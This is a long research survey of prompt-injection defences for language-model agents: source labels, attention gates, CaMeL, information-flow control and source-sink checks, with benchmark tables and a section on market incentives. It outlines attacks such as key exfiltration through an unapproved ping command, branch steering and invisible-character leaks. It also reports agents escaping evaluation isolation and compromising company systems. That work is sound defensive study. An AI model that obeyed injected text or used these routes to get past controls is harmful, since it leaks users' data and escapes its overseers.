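Training determines the model's weights. "Send" means much the same in an email as in a request, so many units should respond equally to both, or the model couldn't understand the email. A forum post, *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks*, makes the same point about labels in general. Engineers can ensure that every layer has access to the label, but they can't ensure that the model never obeys the labeled text.

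Just after the embedding, a linear probe could correctly identify every token as instruction or data, whether the model used segment labels or rotation. In later layers, the probe's accuracy with segment labels fell to about the level of a standard model, while its accuracy with rotation stayed higher. Although the rotated version of Llama 3.1 8B had information about each token's source, it still represented some of the attacker's text as something to carry out. The internal pattern that marks text as an instruction appeared on 15% of the tokens in planted commands, compared with 39% in the standard model. The rotated model obeyed planted commands almost twice as often when they were given unrotated embeddings, so the rotation accounted for some of its resistance.

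Part of the problem is normalisation, a routine step that rescales a token's numbers to a standard size. If a label has length 1 and the rest of the embedding has length 10, rescaling the total to 1 shrinks the label to about 0.1. If the rest grows to 100 during training, the label shrinks to about 0.01. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) therefore multiply the label by a factor that training can increase. They also add a learned adjustment to attention in every layer, which mainly reduces how strongly the assistant's tokens attend to external content. They first teach the model what four source labels mean, then train it to resist injections. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injections, and say the model also withstood adaptive attacks by someone with access to its weights.

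*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) takes a more direct approach by adding the label again at every layer. This made models with three to eight billion parameters 1.6 to 9.2 times more robust than earlier labeling methods did against attacks that used the model's internal numbers to search for effective text. The wide range suggests the gain depends heavily on the model and the training.

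*Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a "do not execute" mark that developers can apply to a passage without changing the original model's weights. In training, the target for each passage with a planted instruction is the original model's answer without that instruction, so the model should still use information from marked passages. The paper reports that the mark stopped fixed attacks with no loss of utility, but all six of its benchmarks used attacks written without knowledge of the defence.

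The name for that mark comes from the NX bit, which tells a processor not to run anything in a given area of memory. The comparison makes the language model's protection sound stronger than it is, because a processor enforces the bit, whereas a network only learns from examples a tendency to respect the mark. Pant and colleagues note that even for ordinary computers, each hardware protection stopped only particular kinds of attack, and a full defence also needed changes to programming languages and to the software that runs programs.

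### Learned attention gates

A label has an indirect effect, through whatever the model learns to do with it. Shilov and colleagues intervene where information moves between tokens. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, which specialise in different jobs such as copying text or following instructions. Their method gives every head a set of gates that reduce its attention to text from particular sources. The attention formula from the beginning becomes

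weight(*i*, *j*) = *s*ᵢⱼ · exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*n*) / Σ *s*ᵢₘ · exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*n*), with the sum over all *m* ≤ *i*,

where the gate *s*ᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the sources of tokens *i* and *j*. Suppose a head is choosing between the user's request and an injected command, and would normally give each half of its attention. With gates of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the command, the request gets 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, and the command gets 9%. A head that follows instructions can in this way lose most of its access to an email while a head that extracts facts keeps it. If all the text comes from one source, the gates cancel and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

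The method distinguishes trusted text, untrusted text and role tags, so each head needs nine gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 heads, so the method trains 46,080 numbers, while Meta-SecAlign trains 349 million on the same model. The researchers used Meta-SecAlign's training examples and preference method, so comparing the two mostly shows the effect of restricting what training can change.

| Measure | Llama-3.3-70B | With Meta-SecAlign | With attention gates |
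|---|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive attacker's success rate | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Difficult exam questions, with five worked examples | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

The adaptive attacker in the first row is RL-Hammer, which learns by reinforcement. On GPT-OSS-20B its best success rates were 97% without a defence, 85% with Meta-SecAlign and 10% with the gates. (The AgentDojo scores for Meta-SecAlign are lower than the ones Chen and colleagues reported, so the two sets of results shouldn't be mixed.)

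The exam result shows why training fewer parameters can help. When the prompt contained worked examples, Meta-SecAlign's model often answered one of them instead of the final question. It had similar trouble in conversations. In one, it had been writing a recipe when the user asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, and it returned to the recipe instead of answering. Training on narrow data had taught it a shortcut for locating the real instruction. The gates apparently have too few trainable parameters to learn such a shortcut, but they reduced utility on AgentDyn by almost half.

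RL-Hammer's success rates are low partly because the attacker failed to learn. When it trained against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded so rarely that it got little feedback. An attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign beat the gates more often than the one trained against them directly. A more persistent attacker might find a way to start learning.

A stronger test gave the attacker the model's weights. The researchers took an existing method that searches for effective text and had GPT-5.6 Sol revise it 50 times to defeat the gates. The revised method then searched for a working string of 120 tokens for each of 200 tasks, and found one for more than half of them within the computing budget. Reaching 50% took about three times as much computing as it did against the undefended model or Meta-SecAlign. Tripling the computing an attacker needs is useful, especially since someone attacking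 a company's closed model can't run this kind of search on it directly. But the gates are far from a boundary that no input can cross, and Shilov and colleagues say a capable attacker may still succeed.

With the trained gates, most heads shifted attention away from untrusted text, but a minority shifted towards it, and those seem to help the model notice attacks. The original GPT-OSS-20B flagged 11% of injected emails. It flagged 28% with only the minority's gates switched on, and 3% with all the gates on. A model that ignores an injection is safe from it, but the company would probably also want to know that someone is attacking its users.

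### Hard attention masks

If a gate is exactly zero, one token can't attend to another. This hard mask blocks the connection whatever the attacker writes. Deciding which connections to block is difficult, since a summary still has to draw on the email. Blocking only the direct connection wouldn't stop an injection, because another token may take in information from the email in one layer and pass that information on in the next.

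*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) applies a hard mask to Llama-3-8B without retraining it. The software assigns each token one of five trust levels, from the system message down to web pages, and adds a cryptographic signature so that any change to the level can be detected. The attack success rate fell from about 50% to zero on two fixed sets of prompts, 346 in total. The protected model's output matched the original's for 93.1% of tokens, but a response took 9.2 seconds instead of 4.4.

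The paper also offers a theorem that less trusted text can't affect the model's internal numbers for more trusted text. But the mask printed in the paper does the reverse, stopping a web page's tokens from reading the user's request while letting the request's tokens read the web page. If the mask were reversed, the theorem would hold but would add very little. The request usually comes before the web page, and no token in these models can read a later one, so the page already can't affect the request. The answer is what needs protecting, and it comes after both. Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level among the tokens that led to it, so an answer based on a web page counts as web text and the theorem doesn't protect it. The only support for the zero success rate is therefore the results on fixed prompts in a single-author preprint.

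A mask could still be useful if the model chose its actions in a part of the network that untrusted text never reached, and read the email only to fill in the content. Pant and colleagues exempt such masks from their theorem. But an assistant built that way couldn't decide what to do based on what an email said, which rules out tasks like adjusting a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice.

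### Separate encoders

The strongest separation would process trusted and untrusted text with different weights. The forum post on architecture choice proposes adapting an older translation design, in which an encoder reads the source text and a decoder writes the output. The adapted model would have two encoders, one for the trusted prompt and one for untrusted text. In every decoder layer, some attention heads would read only from the prompt's encoder and others only from the text's encoder. Training would reward the model for obeying the prompt and penalise it for obeying anything else. For example, if the prompt asked for a French translation of a text that begins with a request to translate it into Russian, the correct output would be the whole text in French, including the request.

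The hope is that one group of heads would learn to follow commands and the other only to read. But both groups feed the same decoder, which would still need to represent the distinction between a command to follow and one to translate. The post suggests that the decoder might have to be much larger if it didn't learn this distinction. A less resource-intensive version reserves a single number in each token's representation to record the token's source, and stops later layers from overwriting it.

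No test of the two-encoder design appears to have been published. The model would have to ignore instructions in its own output, which could make it worse at reasoning step by step. The post recommends the design for specialised jobs such as scanning suspicious text, not as a general assistant. A company could add labels or gates to an existing model, but it would probably have to train a two-encoder model from scratch.

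### Obstacles to a full solution

Little suitable data exists for training these designs from scratch. Language models are first trained on huge quantities of web text, which doesn't mark which sentences are instructions with authority and which are material to process. *ASIDE* gives this as a reason for not learning two separate embeddings for every word. The tested designs therefore start from a model that has already learned to treat all text alike, and try to teach it the distinction with a comparatively tiny set of examples. Wu and colleagues, who used fewer than 300,000, suggest adding source labels during the first stage of training, but someone would have to decide how to label the web text. All of it could be marked as data, though it's unclear whether a model could learn to follow instructions well from text it had been taught never to obey.

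Any useful design must also let untrusted text affect the output. Zhang and colleagues therefore aim to let external content influence what the model writes, but not as an instruction. That is the right goal, but the distinction depends on what the text means, and attention has no built-in way to enforce it. The gates and labels can only make the model more likely to learn the distinction.

Labels are harder to assign in a conversation than in a single request. *ASIDE* has only two categories, although more rotations could provide more, and its tests cover only one exchange. Researchers disagree on how far to trust the model's own earlier words. Shilov and colleagues treat them as trusted, Zhang and colleagues give them a separate label, and the two-encoder proposal treats them as untrusted. If an assistant copies an attacker's sentence into its summary and the software marks the summary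 as trusted, the attacker's sentence becomes trusted too. If the software gives the summary the same low trust as the email, everything the assistant later does based on the summary is also suspect. No labelling scheme settles the README case, since strict separation, as Shilov and colleagues say, applies only when external content is meant purely as data.

It is also unclear how well these results would carry over to the most capable models. Most of the tests used models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the largest model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, is well behind the current best. The gates give some reason for optimism, since they worked at least as well on the 70-billion-parameter model as on the smaller one. In the same RL-Hammer test, GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model without gates, had a worst result of 36%, compared with 10% for the gated GPT-OSS-20B. But larger models do more complicated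 work with tools, which is where rotation failed and where the gates reduced performance the most. The gates also need the standard form of attention. Some newer designs use linear attention, which takes less compute but never calculates a separate weight for each earlier token, so there is nothing for a gate to multiply.

None of these papers names a frontier developer that uses such a design, and no company appears to have announced one. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B on the instruction hierarchy, and outside researchers added the gates. Companies publish little about the architecture of their closed models, so one of them may be using a similar design.

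## Limits enforced outside the model

Training and architectural changes are meant to stop the model from obeying an injection. A system-level defence assumes that the model will sometimes obey, and uses ordinary software to limit what happens next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program running on an operating system. The operating system checks each of the program's requests, such as one to open a file, against a security policy and refuses whatever the policy forbids, without judging whether the program is trustworthy. Security engineers call the component that does this a reference monitor.

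A reference monitor protects only against the actions it checks. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly let the agent run `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The monitor must also prevent the model from bypassing it. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both companies.

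### The two-model pattern

Suppose a user tells an email assistant to send Bob the document he asked for in his last email. An ordinary agent fetches the email, and the same model that reads it chooses every later tool call. If Bob has forwarded a message from an attacker below his request, the attacker's text can influence all of those calls.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing this work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Between them is a controller, a piece of ordinary software that runs the tools and stores the results under names such as $VAR1. For Bob's document, the steps would be:

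1. The privileged model requests Bob's last email. The controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests an answer to the question "Which document does $VAR1 ask for?" The controller inserts the email, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model requests the file named in $VAR2, which the controller stores as $VAR3.
4. The privileged model requests that $VAR3 go to Bob, and the controller sends it.

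The privileged model receives only the names of the variables, so the attacker's text can't make it delete the user's mail or search for passwords. Willison allows the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if software can verify that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would defeat it. He also missed a flaw, which the CaMeL paper pointed out two years later. Suppose the assistant doesn't have Bob's address, so the privileged model must also ask the quarantined model to find it in $VAR1. The attacker's text may lead the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then makes the same requests as it would without an attack, but the document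 goes to the attacker.

### CaMeL on the same task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

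```
email    = last_email_from("Bob")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", email)
address  = ask_quarantined("What address does Bob give?", email)
document = find_file(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. Nothing fetches the email before this point, so its text can't affect the plan.

The interpreter attaches labels to each value. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, the labels record the value's sources and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels. *CaMeLoT* gives its own version of this rule by ranking sources from most to least trusted:

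trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model.

A derived value takes the highest rank among the values it depends on. The address in this example depends on an untrusted email and on the quarantined model's output, so it gets the "quarantined model" rank.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call. In Willison's example, fetching an email is always allowed, while sending one requires a trusted recipient. The interpreter sends the document if the quarantined model returns an address the user already trusts, but asks the user first if it returns the attacker's address. A policy can also use the label for permitted readers to stop the assistant from sending Bob a file he isn't entitled to see.

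This design can also improve privacy. The quarantined model has an easier job than the privileged one, so it could be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the email.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL offers a scoped guarantee, the second of the four standards for "solved". The guarantee holds if the user's request is trustworthy, the labels and policies are right, and the interpreter works correctly. Untrusted content then can't add a tool call to the plan, and no call runs unless its policy allows it. This is true of every possible email, including those with attacks that nobody has tested.

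*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security, which people often merge. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security concerns the values in those calls. Using two models secures control flow, but data-flow security depends on the labels and policies, which check where a value came from but not whether it is correct.

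An attacker can therefore still supply a wrong value of an allowed type. If the forwarded message makes the quarantined model answer "Salary review" instead of "Project plan", and Bob is a trusted recipient who may read both files, the policy allows the email and Bob gets the wrong document. The same applies to any condition in the plan. If the program pays a bill only when an email says the goods have arrived, a false email can trigger the payment.

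CaMeL also doesn't prevent false summaries. If the user asks what Bob wrote, the quarantined model might report that he cancelled a meeting when he didn't, and no policy would stop CaMeL from displaying that text. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this kind of harm. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes preventing it a separate requirement called judgment integrity, under which an agent's decisions may depend only on content relevant to its task. An agent that reviews scientific papers would violate this requirement if a hidden sentence of praise raised a paper's score, even if the agent called only the right tools.

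Information can also leak through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing. Suppose a plan fetches a public web page only if a private email mentions a merger. The email's text never leaves the computer, but anyone who sees the request for the page learns about the merger. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side-channel leaks. One used an indirect dependency, and in the other the attacker triggered an error whose effects revealed private data.

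The assumption about the user's request can fail too. A user may paste in text from a hostile website, and CaMeL will treat it as part of the request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a similar problem when several agents work together. An attacker stores an injection in a database, one agent passes it on, and a second agent's privileged model reads it directly and bases its plan on the attacker's instruction.

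### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of the more complex ways to separate untrusted text from actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, several of which need much less software than CaMeL.

| Pattern | What the system does | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the choice, if the attacker can influence the user's request |
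| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Two models | A quarantined model reads the data and a privileged model acts | Change the values that the quarantined model extracts |
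| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the removal |

For example, a company might want an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate, isolated model checks each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to have that file sent to accounts, but can't use it to affect how the agent treats any other file. The attacker could have done the same by uploading a fake invoice.

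A fixed plan gives less protection when the tools in it are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that has committed to using only two seemingly harmless commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a similar weakness in an agent that can edit its own settings. Withdrawing approval for a dangerous command doesn't help if the agent may still edit its settings, because it can restore the approval.

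Drafting replies is difficult to do safely under any of these patterns. An attacker's email could make the quarantined model hide private information in its draft using invisible characters. The plan would be correct, the reply would go to the intended recipient, and a user who read the draft carefully would see nothing wrong.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may see it. Narisetty and colleagues connect integrity labels to Biba's 1977 model. When Biba's rules are applied to an agent, reading untrusted data lowers the agent's integrity, and it then can't authorise an important action.

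Enforcing limits outside the model doesn't require a complete plan in advance. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, calls its planner before every action but hides untrusted tool results from it. The planner can therefore choose the next step after seeing how the last one went, as long as it doesn't need to read the untrusted text. This flexibility can require many more tokens. When Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and FIDES used 29.6 times as many.

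Someone also has to assign the first labels correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, data that someone forgets to label defaults to "trusted" in the deployed form of FIDES, so one oversight can give a stranger's text the user's authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a language model mixes all its inputs, so if it reads one secret file and ten public ones, it is hard to determine which sentences of the answer depend on the secret. The software can label the whole answer secret, which is safe but may stop the agent from sharing anything.

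*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the checks into a programming language. The agent writes its actions as code in Scala 3, and the compiler rejects any code that could leak classified data or that uses a permission the agent doesn't have. The compiler checks the code before it runs and treats the model as a possible attacker, whether or not anyone has injected a prompt.

### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

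Companies often want a check they can add to an existing product without rebuilding it. OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, which looks for the two things an attacker needs: a way to influence the system (a source) and an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink). For example, a hostile web page is a source, and the ability to follow links is a sink because a link's address can carry data to whoever owns the site.

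OpenAI's protection at the sink, Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. OpenAI applies it when ChatGPT Atlas visits or bookmarks a page and when Deep Research, its tool for long investigations, searches or follows links. Programs that ChatGPT creates run in an isolated sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so Safe Url is a second layer. OpenAI doesn't publish how often Safe Url misses a transmission.

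Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 applies similar reasoning to data theft. The theft requires three conditions, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. Meta's Rule of Two, published on 31 October 2025, turns this idea into a design rule. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) traces Meta's rule to both his trifecta and an earlier rule from Google's Chrome team.

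Both are easy to remember and need no new software, but they don't cover every harm. Ariel Fogel's warning about attacks that need only two properties fits the attacker goals that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list. An assistant that handles private data and untrusted content but can't communicate externally could still delete an urgent email or move it to a folder the user never opens. Even an assistant that can only read and summarise could mislead its user. The trifecta is a sound test for one kind of theft, but a developer who uses it as a general safety test will miss sabotage and deception.

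### Adaptive attacks on system-level defences

Most evidence for these defences comes from fixed attacks, which made many model-level defences look much better than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested whether this was also true of Progent, a defence that checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes Progent's rules for each task and can update them after seeing tool results, but ordinary software enforces them.

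The researchers used AgentDojo with a small agent model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the first eight user tasks in each of three settings. In their adaptive attack, they disguised the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, hoping the model writing the rules would permit it. They ran the whole experiment three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
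|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried one handwritten attack, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used automated searches and hundreds of human attackers. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this type, and they describe their results as preliminary. Progent's designers had found that their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

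*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, points to a remaining weakness in Progent and another defence, DRIFT. Both consult a language model while the agent is running, and an attacker could target that model. *AutoDojo* tested its attacks against a different version of this model from the one used to develop them, so it treats its measured success rates as lower bounds.

Simple checks can work well when the thing to protect is easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Software can search a response for a known password, but it can't search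 for a misleading summary in the same way.

A policy's details matter as much as its principle. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's ideas and Progent to agents that run shell commands, and tested the adaptations on five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the difference from an undefended agent was too small to distinguish from chance. The adaptations were simplified, so the test doesn't refute CaMeL itself, but it does show that a developer can borrow the principle and get little protection, perhaps because one shell command can do so many things.

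### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion modestly on AgentDojo. In figures from its designers, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

However, AgentDojo suits a system that plans in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. To pay a particular bill, for example, the agent always reads the file and sends the money. They therefore built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning and include helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, followed by the attack success rate.

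| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Like CaMeL, DRIFT starts with a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it, which kept more than half of the original utility. The tests used fixed, fairly weak attacks, so the low attack success rates against DRIFT don't show how it would do against an attacker who targeted that component.

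The zero partly reflects how Li and colleagues designed the test. They chose only tasks that defeat a fixed plan, and they told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although CaMeL relies on confirmation when a policy can't approve an action. A mixture of tasks would give a result between the two benchmarks. If CaMeL failed all six AgentDojo tasks that need replanning, its 77% overall implies that it completed about 82% of the rest. If a share *r* of someone's tasks needs replanning, CaMeL would then complete about

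0.82 × (1 − *r*)

of them, or 41% if *r* is one half. This is only a rough guide, because real tasks are often longer than AgentDojo's. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) gives a lower figure for a different benchmark, where attacks on CaMeL succeeded less than 2% of the time but it completed only 13.3% of tasks, even without an attack.

In the adaptive test, Progent also lowered the agent's utility from 45.2% to about 26% and made it need about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

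### Plans with more branches

Researchers have since tried to make fixed plans more flexible. Foerster and colleagues applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. Their privileged model writes a program without seeing the screen, so the program has to cover many possible situations in advance. At each point, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against an expected condition, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran.

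They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, counting a task as a success if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the same Claude-based system completed 28% of the tasks in that set. A better system prompt raised the completion rate from 18% to 58% on a set of 60 tasks with three attempts each, so some of the lost utility may come from poor planning rather than the security restriction.

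Attackers can exploit the added branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one example, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner, the quarantined model reports a banner, and the agent clicks on the advertisement as it follows its legitimate plan for closing banners. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both. The attacker still couldn't add actions to the plan. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

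*CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before it runs. In one example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, possibly after a long investigation. *CaMeLoT* converts the plan into a diagram of all its possible steps and uses a model checker, a program that searches the diagram for violations. If the checker finds a route without an approval, *CaMeLoT* sends that route back to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. *CaMeLoT* may reject some safe plans because it also considers ways of running loops that would never happen. *SPA* (2026) extends planning in advance to agents that continue working across several requests.

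### Solving the problem or avoiding it

The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, says that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved", mainly because users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison is nervous about asking ordinary users to do this, because he has worked in application security for two decades and still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system. He nevertheless called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

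There is a good case for calling such guarantees a solution. SQL injection is a solved problem even though a parameterised query can't take a table name as a parameter or detect a false value. Many useful tasks also have predictable steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant would need untrusted data to determine which actions it takes or in what order. Foerster and colleagues argue that computer tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than people assume, and that better planners will complete more of them without weakening the guarantee.

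The opposing argument is that people want agents for the very tasks they can't specify in advance. In the README case, a plan written before the agent has read the file can't include the installation steps. Narisetty and colleagues give the milder example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request. They regard tasks like this, in which untrusted text must lead to an action, as the deepest open problem for these defences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises a related difficulty with policies, which is that an agent's purpose changes with each conversation. A phone app's purpose is fixed, so its developer can list the permissions it needs.

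Current ways of relaxing these limits bring back some of the original risk. Progent and DRIFT let a model revise the rules during a task, which preserves more of the agent's usefulness but means an attacker's text could influence the revisions. CaMeL can ask the user to approve an action that its policy would otherwise block, but this relies on the user's judgment, and few testers in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code refused a clearly dangerous command.

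CaMeL solves the problem of unauthorised actions for tasks whose steps follow from the user's request, even for inputs that nobody has tested. It leaves open how an agent that must take new instructions from what it reads should decide which ones to accept. AgentDojo and AgentDyn don't show which kind of task is more common in practice, because their designers chose the mix of tasks.

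## Whether commercial incentives leave the research under-funded

CaMeL has been public since 2025, but according to an SC Media article sponsored by the security company Sophos, no mainstream software for running agents uses it or the two-model pattern. The article's examples include Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI.

One possible explanation is that companies have too little to gain from such defences. The argument has five premises:

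1. Buyers can't judge how secure an agent is, so they won't pay more for a better one.
2. Some of the harm from an insecure agent falls on people other than its developer.
3. A fundamental solution would also benefit competitors who hadn't paid for it.
4. Companies can release patches and filters sooner than new architectures.
5. Restrictions make agents less useful, so a company that adds them may lose customers.

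If these are true, companies will spend less on fundamental research than it is worth to society. Fundamental research here means work on making systems resist attacks nobody has tried yet, rather than finding and fixing particular attacks on a product.

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that systems are often insecure because the people who could protect them have little incentive to do so.

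### What buyers can judge

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. Suppose a secure email assistant is worth $30 a month to a customer, an insecure one is worth $10, and half of those on sale are secure. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay about $20. If the secure assistant costs $22 to provide, its developer loses money and stops selling it, even though customers would pay up to $30 for an assistant they knew was secure. Only insecure assistants remain, and the price falls to $10.

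Schulhoff describes something similar among companies that sell defences. In his account, which he calls "somewhat speculative", a vendor runs an automated attacker against a customer's model, shows the customer the alarming results and then sells them a filter. The customer learns little about its own model from this, because automated attackers succeed against every model. The vendor usually tests the filter with fixed attacks that were written for other systems. People in the industry told Schulhoff that many evaluations are only in English, even though translating an attack is a well-known way to get past a filter. Schulhoff sells attack testing himself, so he competes for some of the same budgets.

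Akerlof's model fits imperfectly, because his sellers know which cars are bad. The designers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had mostly reported good results in their own tests and may well have believed them. Buyers still can't reward quality that neither side can measure, but better tests would then help honest sellers as well as buyers.

VentureBeat surveyed 100 technical decision-makers and reported that 34.7% of organisations had dedicated defences against prompt injection. It asked whether the organisation had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". A company that had bought a useless filter would answer yes, while one that had stopped its agents from sending email by removing the tool might answer no. The remaining 65.3% includes people who didn't know. The 34.7% figure can't be a share of exactly 100 answers, though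 it would fit 34 out of 98. Even for a random sample of 98, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, and VentureBeat doesn't explain how it chose the respondents.

The survey is therefore weak evidence about how well companies protect themselves. It is better evidence of their uncertainty, because most respondents without a dedicated product couldn't say whether or when they would buy one. VentureBeat acknowledges that the data don't show why. Some may have lacked the money, and others may have thought their model's built-in safeguards were enough.

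Buyers of the models themselves are now better informed. In Gray Swan's comparison, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. That gives customers a reason to choose Opus 5, and Anthropic's staff used such results to promote it. Such comparisons reward developers for doing well on the published test, however they achieve it. Anderson also warned about evaluations that the seller pays for, because the seller can shop around for a lenient evaluator. A good result from a company the developer hired, such as Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode, is more useful if outsiders can repeat it.

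### Who bears the losses

Anderson compared how banks in different countries handled disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could prove the customer was wrong. In Britain, customers generally had to prove the bank was wrong, which few could do. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security. American banks spent their money more effectively because they had to pay for their mistakes.

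Agent developers are closer to the British position. If a criminal had used EchoLeak, the stolen files would have belonged to Microsoft's customers, and some of the information in them would have belonged to those customers' clients. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's advice to Atlas users with cloud providers' "shared responsibility" terms, under which customers must secure their own part of the system. A developer still loses sales if its product becomes known for leaking data, so it bears some of the cost, but probably less than the victims do.

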